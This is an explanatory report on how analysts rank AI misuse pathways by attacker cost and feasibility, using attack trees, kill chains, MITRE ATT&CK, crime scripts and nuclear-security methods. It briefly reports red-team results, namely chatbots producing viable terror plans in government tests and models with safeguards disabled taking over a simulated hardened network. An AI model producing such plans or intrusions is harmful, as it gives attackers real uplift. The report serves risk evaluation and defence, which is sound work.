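# Ranking misuse pathways for frontier AI by cost and feasibility

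## What a threat pathway is and what a ranking is for

A threat pathway is a sequence of steps by which a given person or group could cause a given harm. Analysts who study AI misuse describe these pathways for frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They estimate what each step would cost an attacker and how often it would succeed. They then rank the pathways, because testing even one properly can take months and nobody has the staff to test them all. The practice comes from threat modelling in computer security, where engineers list the ways an intruder could get into a system and decide which to close first.

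### The parts of a pathway

A burglar wants to steal a painting from the second floor of an office building. He works alone, owns a crowbar and a torch, has one free night, and wants to avoid prison. He is the *threat actor*, defined by his skill, money, access and aims. The *harmful outcome* is that he leaves with the painting, so breaking a window and leaving without it does not count. The steps to that outcome are crossing the yard, getting through an outside door, finding the right room, opening the strongroom where the painting hangs, and leaving unseen.

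Suppose the burglar succeeds at those five steps 95%, 80%, 90%, 10% and 80% of the time (all burglary figures here are invented). Multiplying these gives about 5.5%, the pathway's *feasibility*, which is the probability that this actor completes it if he tries. The strongroom is the *bottleneck*, a step that causes a large share of the failures or accounts for a large share of the cost. *Attacker cost* covers everything the attempt takes from him, including money, hours, skilled labour and the risk of arrest. If each attempt costs him the equivalent of $200, dividing by the feasibility gives a *cost per success* of roughly $3,700.

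What he can do with the crowbar, the torch and a street map is his *baseline*. If he then buys a phone app with the building's floor plan, he finds the room every time, in two minutes instead of twenty. That step is ten times faster, but his chance of getting the painting rises only from 5.5% to 6.1%. (The time he saves may also lower his risk of arrest, which belongs under cost.) If he instead bought a gadget that opened the strongroom on half of his attempts, his chance would rise to 27%.

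*Uplift* is the improvement over the baseline, and the two gadgets show why analysts care where in the pathway it falls. Step probabilities multiply, so doubling the success rate at one step doubles it for the whole pathway. A step that already works 90% of the time can improve by at most one ninth, while the strongroom step can improve by a factor of ten. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring AI uplift as the performance of people working with the model divided by the performance of people working without it. By that measure the app scores 1.1 and the gadget 5. When people working alone score zero, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that somebody can now do what was impossible before. The ratio means little without the baseline, because it is also 5 when success rises from one attempt in a million to five in a million.

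### Cheap, easy and elaborate

This report gives separate meanings to three words that people often use as if they went together. A *cheap* pathway has a low attacker cost per attempt. An *easy* pathway needs little skill and no restricted access, whatever it costs. An *elaborate* pathway has many steps that must all succeed. These properties can combine freely, as the burglar's options show.

| Way in | Cheap? | Easy? | Elaborate? |
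|---|---|---|---|
| Try the ground-floor windows and hope for an open one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pick the back-door lock, after years of practice | Yes | No | No |
| Rent an office in the building and stay behind one evening | No | Yes | No |
| Run ten small errands that anyone could manage, from learning the cleaners' hours to borrowing overalls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tunnel in from the cellar next door | No | No | Yes |

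Films mostly show burglaries from the last row. The fourth row tends to surprise people because a long plan can consist entirely of easy steps. The second route is cheap only for a burglar who can already pick locks. If the burglar had to learn how or hire a locksmith, the same route would belong in a different row.

A pathway that is cheap per attempt can also be expensive per success, depending on which outcomes count as success. Trying windows costs the burglar almost nothing, but at any one building it nearly always fails. If he wants one particular painting, this route is close to worthless. If he would be happy with any laptop from any office in town, it becomes the obvious route, because he can walk down the street trying windows until one opens.

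### The arithmetic of long chains

When steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds of success at the next, the chance of completing all of them is the product of their individual chances. A plan with ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success works about 35% of the time, roughly the same as a plan with three steps at 70% each, which works about 34% of the time. Most people reading the two plans would not judge them equally likely to succeed.

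Help with a single step makes less difference to the ten-step chain than to the three-step one. Making one of the ten steps certain raises the overall chance of success by four percentage points, to 39%, while making one of the three certain raises it by fifteen, to 49%. A tool that raises every one of the ten steps from 90% to 95% does better than either, bringing the overall chance to about 60%. An AI model that is mildly useful at every step can therefore matter more to an elaborate pathway than one that is excellent at a single task, and an evaluation that tests tasks one by one could miss this effect.

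Independence is a strong assumption. A burglar who can defeat the alarm is probably good with locks too. If one underlying talent determined the outcome of all ten steps, the whole chain would succeed about as often as any single step, 90% of the time. Dependence can also lower his chances, as when a noisy entry wakes the guard and makes escape harder. The usual fix is to estimate each step's probability *given that every earlier step has worked*. Multiplying these probabilities gives the correct result whether or not the steps are independent, though they are harder to estimate.

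The burglar can also retry a step if failure goes unnoticed and loses him little. With two independent tries at 70%, at least one succeeds 91% of the time, so a second try at each of the three steps raises the whole plan's chance of success from 34% to 75%. Anyone who dismisses a pathway as fragile because it has many steps is assuming that the attacker gets only one try at each.

### From a test score to a finding about risk

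Most evaluations of AI models measure performance on a task. An analyst cannot tell from the score alone whether the task is a major obstacle for a threat actor or a minor one. A task matters to risk only if doing it well weakens a constraint on some pathway for some threat actor.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes dangerous capabilities in terms of gates and ladders. A *gate* is the point at which a particular actor could realistically cause a particular harm. Its height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. The *ladder* the actor climbs towards the gate consists of money, materials, personnel, expertise, access and tools. Almost every actor starts with some of the ladder built, and a state or a trained expert starts with much of it. An AI model may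 add some of the missing rungs, for example by writing code or troubleshooting a failure. The rungs still missing after that are the actor's *distance to harm*. The same model can therefore get a well-equipped organisation over a gate while leaving a novice far below it.

The ladder-and-gate picture is a useful reminder that whether a model is dangerous depends on who is using it. It is less useful for quantifying the threat. The rungs look interchangeable, so an actor who has nine of ten seems nearly there, even though the tenth may be by far the hardest. The essay also lets both the ladder and the height of the gate depend on the actor, which risks counting the actor's strengths twice. It is simpler to set the gate's height by the outcome and use the ladder for differences between actors. And because a gate is either reached or not, the picture can't represent an attacker who succeeds one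 time in twenty.

The list of what CSIS wants an evaluation to report is more useful in practice. It includes the outcome and its threshold, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. It also includes which human interventions and physical constraints remain, and whether the same capability helps defenders.

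In biology, the constraints that remain can matter a great deal. The essay cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three.) A separate trial put 153 participants in a real laboratory and found no significant effect of AI on completing multi-stage work. The gain in writing protocols did not show up in the laboratory work, which is a separate step. This result offers only limited reassurance, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and one of that size could miss a modest effect.

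Treating an attack plan as a whole threat pathway is a similar mistake, because a plan is only one step and someone still has to carry it out. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that auditors at the US Government Accountability Office got four commercial chatbots to produce plans that experts judged viable.

A harder case is a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. Two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, where an older model had failed every time. AISI had not planted a route into the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the faster model needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. This result is much closer to a finding about risk than a quiz score would be, because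 the test required a series of consecutive steps and bears on the scarcity of expert labour, which limits many attackers.

Still, it leaves several of the CSIS questions open. The models ran with their safeguards disabled. The network's machines had automated protection, but nobody was actively defending them, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The $168 figure is not the full attacker cost, because it excludes the price of obtaining such a model without its safeguards and the risk of being caught. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

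### Working from the pathway to the test

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes misuse threat modelling that runs in the opposite direction, from the attacker to the test. The developer starts with the threat actors and their motives, then considers what each could do with the capabilities that frontier models offer. This should produce realistic descriptions of the most plausible pathways to harm, with the damage to expect from each. The developer uses these to identify which capabilities would raise the risk of severe harm and to set a *capability threshold*, the level at which access to the model would significantly improve an actor's ability to cause that harm, relative to existing tools. The developer then chooses test tasks and decides what score represents the threshold.

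That last translation is the least reliable step, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. A threshold defined as "meaningfully" increasing an amateur's ability to do severe harm needs a great deal of threat modelling before anyone can attach a number to it. Testers can't run the whole pathway because of ethics and expense, so they may have to substitute a multiple-choice test for months of practical work. If a model fails the substitute tasks, that is some reason to think it lacks the capability, provided the testers tried as hard as an attacker would, but a pass doesn't settle whether it has the capability. Similarly, some tests in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has.

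Developers also disagree about how large a contribution should count. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) ties its thresholds to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Read strictly, a model that made an existing pathway ten times cheaper would not meet that threshold, though it would meet one based on uplift.

### Who ranks pathways, and for what decision

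Developers do much of this work themselves. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also have risk-assessment teams. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), though they were asked to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring more than misuse pathways.

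All of them have to choose where to direct limited effort on testing and safeguards, and a ranking is a way to decide. Automated question sets are quick and repeatable, but trials with human participants measure uplift much more directly. Vaccaro and colleagues note that large trials can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models keep arriving. Every extra filter or access check also costs money and gets in the way of legitimate users. The ranking's results inform the terms on which a developer releases a model and the design of its safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes informing these decisions as the purpose of testing before deployment.

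The owner of the building the burglar is targeting faces the same choice, and has money for only one improvement this year. If he bars the windows because they look weakest, the burglar may switch to the back door, which analysts call *substitution*. If he buys a better strongroom because the painting is his most valuable possession, he may lose every laptop in the building. The right purchase depends on how likely the burglar is to use each route, what it costs the burglar, and how much the owner would lose.

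Developers' published priorities lean towards the last of these. OpenAI puts biological tests ahead of others in its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category because biological threats could be more severe. Under the April 2025 version of its separate Preparedness Framework, OpenAI selects capabilities that meet all five of its criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Attacker cost is not among the five, although a pathway that nobody could afford would presumably fail on plausibility. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

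## Laying out pathways: attack trees, attack chains and crime scripts

Before ranking pathways, an analyst has to write them down in a form that shows which steps must all succeed and where the attacker has a choice. Several older fields have methods for this. Computer-security engineers draw attack trees, network defenders divide an intrusion into phases, and criminologists write scripts of how offenders commit particular crimes. Each method was developed for a different kind of attack, and each tends to miss different things when applied to AI misuse.

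### Attack trees and their cost rules

The security specialist Bruce Schneier explained attack trees in a 1999 magazine article, *Attack Trees*, using a safe as the example. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is the *root* at the top of the tree. Below it are four ways to reach that goal: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an *OR node*. Learning the combination splits into finding it written down and getting it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which is an *AND node* because the attacker must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. The branches end in *leaves*, steps that the analyst doesn't break down further.

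Schneier begins by marking each leaf as possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any branch below it is possible, and an AND node only if all of them are. In his illustration, two attacks are possible: cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. The owner can use these marks to see what to defend against, but not to rank the two attacks, so Schneier replaces the marks with costs. An attacker with several options will take the cheapest, so an OR node has the cost of its cheapest branch. At an AND node the attacker has to pay for every branch, so the node's cost is their sum. The analyst works up from the leaves to find the cost of the cheapest attack on the safe.

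In Schneier's attack tree for opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. He then supposes that a pay rise increases the price of the bribe to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to another branch (presumably, Schneier writes, hiring thugs to make threats). Any part of the pay rise that pushed the bribe above $60,000 therefore bought no extra security. The tree shows this substitution before anyone has spent the money. Schneier says his figures are made up, and in a real case somebody would have to find out how much a pay rise changes the price of a bribe.

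He also suggests removing expensive attacks from the tree. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the owner may be able to ignore attacks that cost more than that. This cut-off makes sense for thieves, but it is much harder to justify for an attacker who wants the harm itself, since there is no resale value to compare with the cost.

### One tree, several attackers

Besides cost, leaves can record whether a step needs special equipment or particular skill, whether it is legal, and how likely it is to succeed. The analyst can then look for the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, or the best one for someone with little skill. This keeps an attack's cost separate from its difficulty, as a ranking of misuse pathways must.

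Success probabilities multiply at an AND node, while at an OR node an attacker with one try can pick the branch most likely to work. Suppose one way into a building costs $100 and works 5% of the time, while another costs $1,000 and works 80% of the time. An analyst who carries the lowest cost and the highest probability up the tree separately will write "$100, 80%" at the top, but neither option has both figures. The first option costs $2,000 per success and the second costs $1,250, so the second is cheaper per success despite its higher initial cost. It is safer to calculate cost and probability together for each complete pathway through the tree.

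Shared steps cause a similar problem. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) gives the example of a pickpocket who can succeed by skill or by luck. Both branches need him to walk next to the victim, so one leaf hangs from two places. Order matters as well in the lucky case, since he has to be beside the victim before a traffic accident provides the distraction. If two halves of an AND node both require the same $500 forged pass, simple addition charges the attacker for it twice. Access to an AI model is often a cost of this kind, because an attacker who has paid for it once can use it at every step. (*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) allows for shared steps too, and attaches damage to the nodes alongside cost.)

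These values depend on the attacker. Schneier's "bored graduate students" will probably not bribe or blackmail anyone, so the $20,000 branch can be removed for them. Organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison. The cost of a leaf can also vary with the attacker. The cost estimates in O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, from a handbook on securing servers, assume an attacker who hires other people for each task. For an attacker who already has the skills, hours might be a better unit than dollars.

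The burglar's office building shows how much this can matter. These are invented costs for three different people trying to get inside:

| Way in | Amateur with cash | Trained lock-picker | Employee of a tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the locked back door | $4,000, to hire someone | $100 | $4,000, to hire someone |
| Stay behind after hours | $3,000, to rent an office first | $3,000, to rent an office first | $0 |
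| Bribe a cleaner | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The amateur's cheapest way in is the bribe, the lock-picker's is the back door, and the employee's is staying behind. If an AI model cut the amateur's price for the back door from $4,000 to $2,500, getting in would still cost him $2,000, because the bribe would still be cheaper. If the model could instead teach him to pick the lock for $500, his cost of entry would fall by three quarters, but the lock-picker and the employee would gain nothing.

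Schneier's larger example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. Debates about its security tended to focus on the length of the encryption key. His tree includes many attacks that avoid the encryption entirely, such as taking the message from the user's own computer. Most of these are much easier than breaking the cipher, so a longer key would do little to stop a sensible attacker.

Trees are also reusable. The PGP tree can become one branch of a larger tree about reading somebody's messages, and whoever builds the larger tree needs only the value at the PGP tree's root. Schneier thought this would appeal to security agencies that keep attack expertise in separate compartments. It should also appeal to AI evaluators, because cleared specialists could analyse a sensitive part of a biological pathway in private and share only the result. They would need to share a separate result for each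 threat actor, though, because a single figure would hide the differences in the table above.

### Attack chains

A tree can describe any attack. The attack chain, which its inventors called the intrusion kill chain, describes one kind. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it at Lockheed Martin from an American military procedure for finding and striking targets. An intruder into a computer network, in their account, has to get through seven phases:

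1. Reconnaissance: choosing and researching the target.
2. Weaponization: preparing the malicious payload.
3. Delivery: getting the payload to the target.
4. Exploitation: making it run.
5. Installation: establishing a lasting presence.
6. Command and control: opening a channel for directing the intrusion from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the intruder came for, usually stealing data.

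In attack-tree terms, an attack chain is a single AND node with its branches in a fixed order. Google DeepMind uses such chains to organise its estimates of attack costs.

Hutchins and his colleagues wrote for defenders who face well-funded groups that attack repeatedly. They argue that an intruder must complete all seven phases, while the defender needs to stop only one. They illustrate this with three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery, and while studying the attempt they discover a software exploit that nobody had a defence against. In March the intruders return with a new payload and new delivery arrangements, which get past the earlier detections, but they reuse the same exploit. At least one working defence is in place each time, and by June the defences cover the second phase through the sixth. Intruders have to reuse tools to keep their costs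 down, so defenders can learn something about the next attempt from each one that fails.

The claim that one block breaks the chain holds only for a single attempt by an intruder who has one way of completing the blocked phase. Hutchins and colleagues report three common ways of delivering a payload between 2004 and 2010, so a defender who stopped one would have left two. An analyst who works from the list of phases alone won't anticipate this kind of substitution, because the list has no OR nodes. The economic part of the argument may also be getting weaker. If an AI model can write new tools cheaply for every attempt, intruders have less reason to reuse old ones, and defenders learn less from each failed attempt.

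### ATT&CK

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains a much more detailed catalogue of intruders' behaviour called ATT&CK. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018) that the catalogue groups behaviour under *tactics*, which are the intruder's short-term goals, such as moving stolen data out of a network. Each tactic contains *techniques*, the means of achieving it, and many techniques have sub-techniques. MITRE published the first version in 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the company network section now has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics. Some of that growth comes from wider coverage, as the first version dealt only with Windows.

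Most entries come from public reports of real incidents, and some come from researchers who break into systems for practice. This keeps the catalogue close to what intruders do, but reported incidents are a poor sample of all incidents. Strom and colleagues write that victims never make the vast majority public. The reports also over-represent persistent, organised groups and cover Windows better than Mac or Linux. For AI misuse, the bias towards organised groups may be the most serious of these problems, because evaluators often want to know about novices who could do nothing without a model's help, and such people rarely appear in the reports.

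A catalogue of observations also lags behind events. Until 2019 ATT&CK had no tactic for attacks that damage data or disable systems, because its early versions focused on information theft. MITRE added one after the rise of targeted ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. In October 2026 MITRE added AI-enabled techniques, along with an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Such an entry establishes that intruders used AI, but an evaluator has to determine the baseline separately by asking whether they could have succeeded without it.

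The categories also change. In April 2026, MITRE split the defence evasion tactic into two (*Updates*, 2026). Evaluations that report results by tactic may therefore not be comparable unless they all state which version they used. The share of techniques that a model can perform also doesn't measure how dangerous it is, since a real intrusion uses only a small selection of them.

### Crime scripts

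Network defenders mostly stop tracking intruders once they leave the network. Criminologists have had to follow offenders for longer, because a car thief still has to use or dispose of the car after stealing it. In 1994, Derek Cornish of the London School of Economics proposed a way to record the whole process in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He borrowed the idea of a *script* from cognitive scientists, who had used it for the knowledge that gets people through familiar routines. The standard example is a restaurant meal, in which a customer goes in, waits for a table, orders, eats, pays and leaves.

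Cornish's general script for a crime starts with preparation, often somewhere else. The offender then enters the setting, waits for suitable conditions or creates them, carries out the actions that lead up to the crime, and commits it. The aftermath and the exit follow. The researcher fills in this outline for one specific crime, and blank spaces show where information is missing. Cornish thought such gaps were common. The police, for example, paid more attention to how thieves disguise stolen cars, which helps with detection, than to collecting information that might prevent the thefts.

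His most detailed example is "ringing", which means stealing cars, disguising them and selling them on. He breaks it into theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal, each of which can be a small crime with its own script and people. In an attack tree, this would be an AND node with an OR node under each branch. If there are just two ways of doing each part, there are 32 (2⁵) possible routes from theft to sale. Many of these won't work in practice, and experienced offenders rely on a few that do. But the analyst can look among the rest for what offenders will do after the police close off the usual route.

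Cornish insists that scripts should be specific. Someone who steals a car for a joyride and someone who steals one for export may get into it the same way but have different needs afterwards. A table from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, adapted from Cornish's work, matches each stage of a joyrider's theft from a car park with a way of preventing it, including barriers at the exit and surveillance of the places where joyriders dump cars. Watching those places would not stop an exporter, who means to sell the car. Offenders also adapt to prevention measures. Cornish repeats a report that pickpockets on the underground watched people reading posters about pickpockets, because the readers checked their wallets and so revealed where they kept them.

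Scripts have weaknesses too. They depend heavily on what offenders tell researchers, and Cornish found existing data on car theft too patchy to sort cleanly into different scripts. Ekblom and Gill want to see the approach develop, but in *Rewriting the Script* (2015) they consider its foundation in cognitive science unclear and too narrow. A script also has no rule for adding up costs, so an analyst who wants to know the cheapest of the 32 routes has to turn the script into a tree.

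### What each method leaves out

A gang might use a language model to impersonate a supplier and persuade a company to pay an invoice into the wrong bank account. The attack chain fits the beginning of this fraud reasonably well, since the gang researches a target and delivers a message, and Hutchins and his colleagues allow the "exploitation" phase to target people rather than software. The later phases fit poorly. The gang installs nothing and needs no channel into the company's network, and everything it does with the money has to go into the seventh phase, which is designed around stolen data and further intrusions. ATT&CK could supply observed ways of deceiving the staff, but it concentrates on what intruders do to computer networks and covers much less about getting money out of a bank.

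A script also covers preparation, which includes opening accounts to receive the payments, and aftermath, which includes moving and withdrawing the money. Those stages can limit how much the AI model helps the gang. Suppose the gang already deceives twelve companies a month but has only enough accounts to collect ten payments. A model that raised the number of deceived companies to a hundred would look alarming in a test of persuasion, yet the gang could still collect only ten payments a month, though it might benefit by choosing the ten largest. Cornish points out that different kinds of crime often share services such as money laundering, so a shortage at this stage could hold back many frauds at once.

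A tree could include all of this if the analyst thought of it. An analyst might not think of, for example, the method of a band of art thieves in California, who bypassed the alarms on doors and windows by cutting through the walls of houses with a chainsaw. To catch such oversights, Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this, possibly for months. He admits that an analyst may still miss an attack.

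An analyst who forgets an alternative, as with the chainsaw, may overestimate the cost of the cheapest attack. An analyst who forgets a necessary step, such as withdrawing the money, underestimates the attack's cost and overestimates its chance of success. ATT&CK is good for finding forgotten alternatives in network intrusions, at least those that somebody has already used and reported. Crime scripts are better for finding forgotten steps, especially before and after the main act.

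### Choosing a method for an AI evaluation

Evaluators should use a tree to compare pathways, or to judge whether a safeguard would stop attackers or merely move them to another route, since the other methods have no rule for comparing the costs of alternatives. Trees are also the best option for severe harms with very few past incidents to study, including most of those in biology. For these harms, it would be sensible for two or three groups to draw trees separately before comparing them, because a group working together may settle early on the same few ideas.

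The attack chain is better for testing an AI agent on a simulated network, like the one AISI's test models took over, because it shows the phase at which an agent gets stuck and whether a newer agent gets further. Like the rungs of the CSIS ladder, the seven phases are not interchangeable, so an evaluator should not score an agent by giving each phase equal weight.

ATT&CK is most useful as a check on the other methods. Evaluators can use it to compare the tasks in a cyber test with what intruders have actually done, and to describe the results in terms defenders already use. It is a weak starting point for identifying new kinds of attack that AI makes possible, because it usually includes an attack only after someone has carried it out.

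For fraud, extortion and other crimes where the offender has to collect money or dispose of goods, evaluators should start with the crime script. They can write down the stages from preparation to exit, list the alternatives at each stage using police records, ATT&CK and their own ideas, and then draw the result as a tree to add up the costs. For the invoice fraud, they would then identify the receiving accounts as a step before deciding to spend months testing how persuasive the model's emails are.

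## Putting probabilities on an adversary: lessons from nuclear security and bioterrorism planning

Schneier assumes that an attacker at an OR node in an attack tree, where any one branch is enough, takes the cheapest branch. An analyst could instead ask experts how likely the attacker is to choose each branch, and treat their answers as probabilities. Nuclear security planners mostly follow Schneier's approach and assume that the attacker will find the weakest route. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used probabilities in its first bioterrorism risk assessment, in 2006, and risk analysts were still arguing about that choice five years later.

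### Deciding whom to defend against

No site can afford defences against every conceivable attacker. A government therefore writes a *design basis threat*, which describes the intentions and capabilities of the attackers a nuclear site must withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains how to write one in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). Officials begin with a national assessment of possible adversaries, which covers their numbers, funding, skills, tools, willingness to die and chances of getting help from an insider. They exclude adversaries who could not cause unacceptable harm or do not want to, and group the rest into types. They then adjust these types for policy reasons and fit the result to a particular site.

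Officials should not drop an adversary from the written threat just because the site's present defences would stop him. If they did, the IAEA reasons, an operator might later remove a defence because no listed adversary required it. The IAEA also asks for traits that could realistically occur together, because combining the most extreme traits of several adversaries could produce a lone fanatic with an army's equipment.

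When officials make policy adjustments, caution about poor intelligence tends to raise the capabilities they assume, while cost-benefit arguments can lower them. Above a certain level of capability, the state takes over the main responsibility for defence from the site's operator. A site that can withstand its design basis threat has therefore met an agreed standard, but a stronger attacker might still get through, and the standard does not include an estimate of how likely an attack is.

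### Detecting the intruder in time

Once officials have decided which attacker to plan for, an analyst looks for ways into the site. An *adversary sequence diagram* represents the site as nested areas around the target, separated by layers of protection. Each layer contains the doors, fences, walls or gates that an intruder might get through. The analyst assigns each of these a probability of detecting the intruder and a time it would delay him.

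Even a simple site has many routes to the target. In the sample site in Rodriguez's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* (2007), the layers offer 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2 ways through, which makes 72 routes. A thief also has to get out, possibly by a different route, so there are 5,184 round trips. The diagram can include a "jump" where a single wall separates the outer part of a building from the innermost room. An analyst who had included a jump in a diagram of the California houses might have anticipated the use of a chainsaw.

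Detection is useful only if guards can arrive before the intruder finishes. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), from a training course on nuclear security, calls this the principle of timely detection. The *critical detection point* is the last point on a route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. Oak Ridge National Laboratory teaches analysts to find it by adding up the delays backwards from the thief's exit until they exceed the response time. The arithmetic is simple enough that *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) offered a version for a hand-held programmable calculator.

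Suppose the owner of the office building hires guards who arrive 300 seconds after an alarm, and the burglar comes in by the back door. The figures below are invented. They assume that the alarms work independently and that any alarm that goes off does so as the burglar begins the step it covers.

| Step | Chance of an alarm | Time the step takes | Time he still needs when the step begins |
|---|---|---|---|
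| Cross the yard | 20% | 30 seconds | 420 seconds |
| Get through the back door | 50% | 60 seconds | 390 seconds |
| Climb the stairs and find the room | 60% | 90 seconds | 330 seconds |
| Open the strongroom | 90% | 180 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Leave with the painting | 0% | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |

Guards who respond to an alarm on the stairs arrive with 30 seconds to spare, but those who respond to the strongroom alarm arrive a minute too late. The stairs are therefore the critical detection point, and only the three alarms up to there count, even though the strongroom alarm is the best in the building. The chance that all three miss the intruder is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%, so the *probability of interruption* is 84%.

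Making that alarm perfect would leave the probability of interruption at 84%. A strongroom door that took 90 seconds longer to open would raise it to about 98%, because guards responding to the strongroom alarm would then arrive in time. A tool that opened the original door 20 seconds faster would make no difference, but with one that saved 60 seconds, the burglar would need only 270 more seconds when he reached the stairs. Guards responding to the stairs alarm would then also arrive too late, and the probability would fall to 60%.

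Now suppose he can also come over the roof and through a skylight, where alarms would detect him early enough only 58% of the time. The probability of interruption for the whole building is then 58%, because Sandia National Laboratories rates a site by its weakest path. Spending more on the back door would not change that rating.

The guards also have to stop the intruder once they arrive. Sandia's course defines a system's effectiveness as the probability of interruption multiplied by the *probability of neutralization*, which is the chance that guards who interrupt an intruder then overcome him. But multiplying the probability of interruption along a path by a neutralization figure from a crude computer model is a practice its slides call "now-discredited." Analysts working on real sites add detail to the path until they have a full attack scenario, and then simulate it. Both probabilities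 have to describe the same attack, because a larger group of intruders may be harder to overcome but is also easier to detect.

All these probabilities describe alarms, doors and guards, and none requires estimating whether the burglar will come or which route he prefers. The method is therefore hard to dispute within its scope, but the owner can't use it to decide whether to spend more on protection against burglary than against fire.

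### Event trees and the 2006 bioterrorism assessment

A government with a biodefence budget has to compare threats, and DHS borrowed a method for this from engineering safety. An *event tree* starts with an initial event and works forward through what could happen next. After a pipe breaks in a factory, a pump may start or fail, and if it fails, a valve may close or stick. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each route, as for the steps of a threat pathway, to get the probability of the outcome at its end. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its damage and adding up the results gives the expected loss. An attack tree works backward from the attacker's goal instead.

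DHS completed its first bioterrorism assessment in January 2006 and published a report on it that October, according to the National Research Council, which DHS asked to review the work. The assessment used an event tree that followed an attack in stages, from the choice of attacker and biological agent, through preparation and possible intervention by the authorities, to the casualties. Specialists supplied probabilities, including some for the terrorists' own choices, so that DHS could rank the agents by risk.

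The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and needlessly complicated probability models, some far more detailed than the existing data could justify. DHS could fix these faults and keep its method. The committee also raised a more basic objection, questioning whether an event tree is suitable at all for modelling intelligent adversaries such as terrorists, who can observe defences and choose accordingly.

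Replacing a valve in a factory pump doesn't make the pump more likely to fail, but a burglar who sees a new lock on the back door may well try the roof. Suppose a burglar wants to steal a painting, and experts conclude from past burglaries that he will use the back door 90% of the time and the skylight 10%. If guards who arrive in time always catch him, he gets away with the painting on 16% of attempts by the back door and 42% by the skylight. The owner can afford either a better alarm on the back door, which would reduce the 16% to 8%, or a stronger skylight, which would reduce the 42% to 10%.

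| Improvement | Chance of theft if he keeps to the 90/10 split | Chance of theft if he always takes the best route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 42% |
| Better back-door alarm | 11.4% | 42% |
| Stronger skylight | 15.4% | 16% |

An owner who relied on the middle column would buy the alarm, but it would be a waste of money against a burglar who had studied the building.

The Department of Homeland Security wrote a technical response to a draft of the review. It later said it would adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in its biennial updates, which left the department to decide which recommendations met that description.

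### The defence of probabilities, and the alternatives

Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, replied to a commentary on the review by Parnell and colleagues. They cited more than thirty years of experience with probabilistic risk analysis in fields such as industrial safety and medical decision-making, but accepted that its use for terrorism was new and controversial. That experience only modestly supports using the method for terrorism, since most of it comes from problems in which nobody is trying to defeat the analysis.

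A better argument, from a 2010 *Risk Analysis* article by Ezell and colleagues, is that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns a terrorist's choice, a natural hazard or an engineered system. An analyst who doesn't know which route the burglar will take can express that uncertainty as a probability without claiming that the burglar chooses at random. Ezell and colleagues considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk.

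This reply does make the event tree work in the example above. The owner can ask the experts again how the burglar would behave after the back door gets its new alarm. If they say he would use the skylight 95% of the time, the chance of theft comes to about 40%, and the owner can see that the alarm is a poor purchase. But someone has to repeat the questions for every defence under consideration, and the experts have to work out the burglar's response in their heads. An analyst who reuses the old probabilities to compare new defences makes the mistake that worried the committee.

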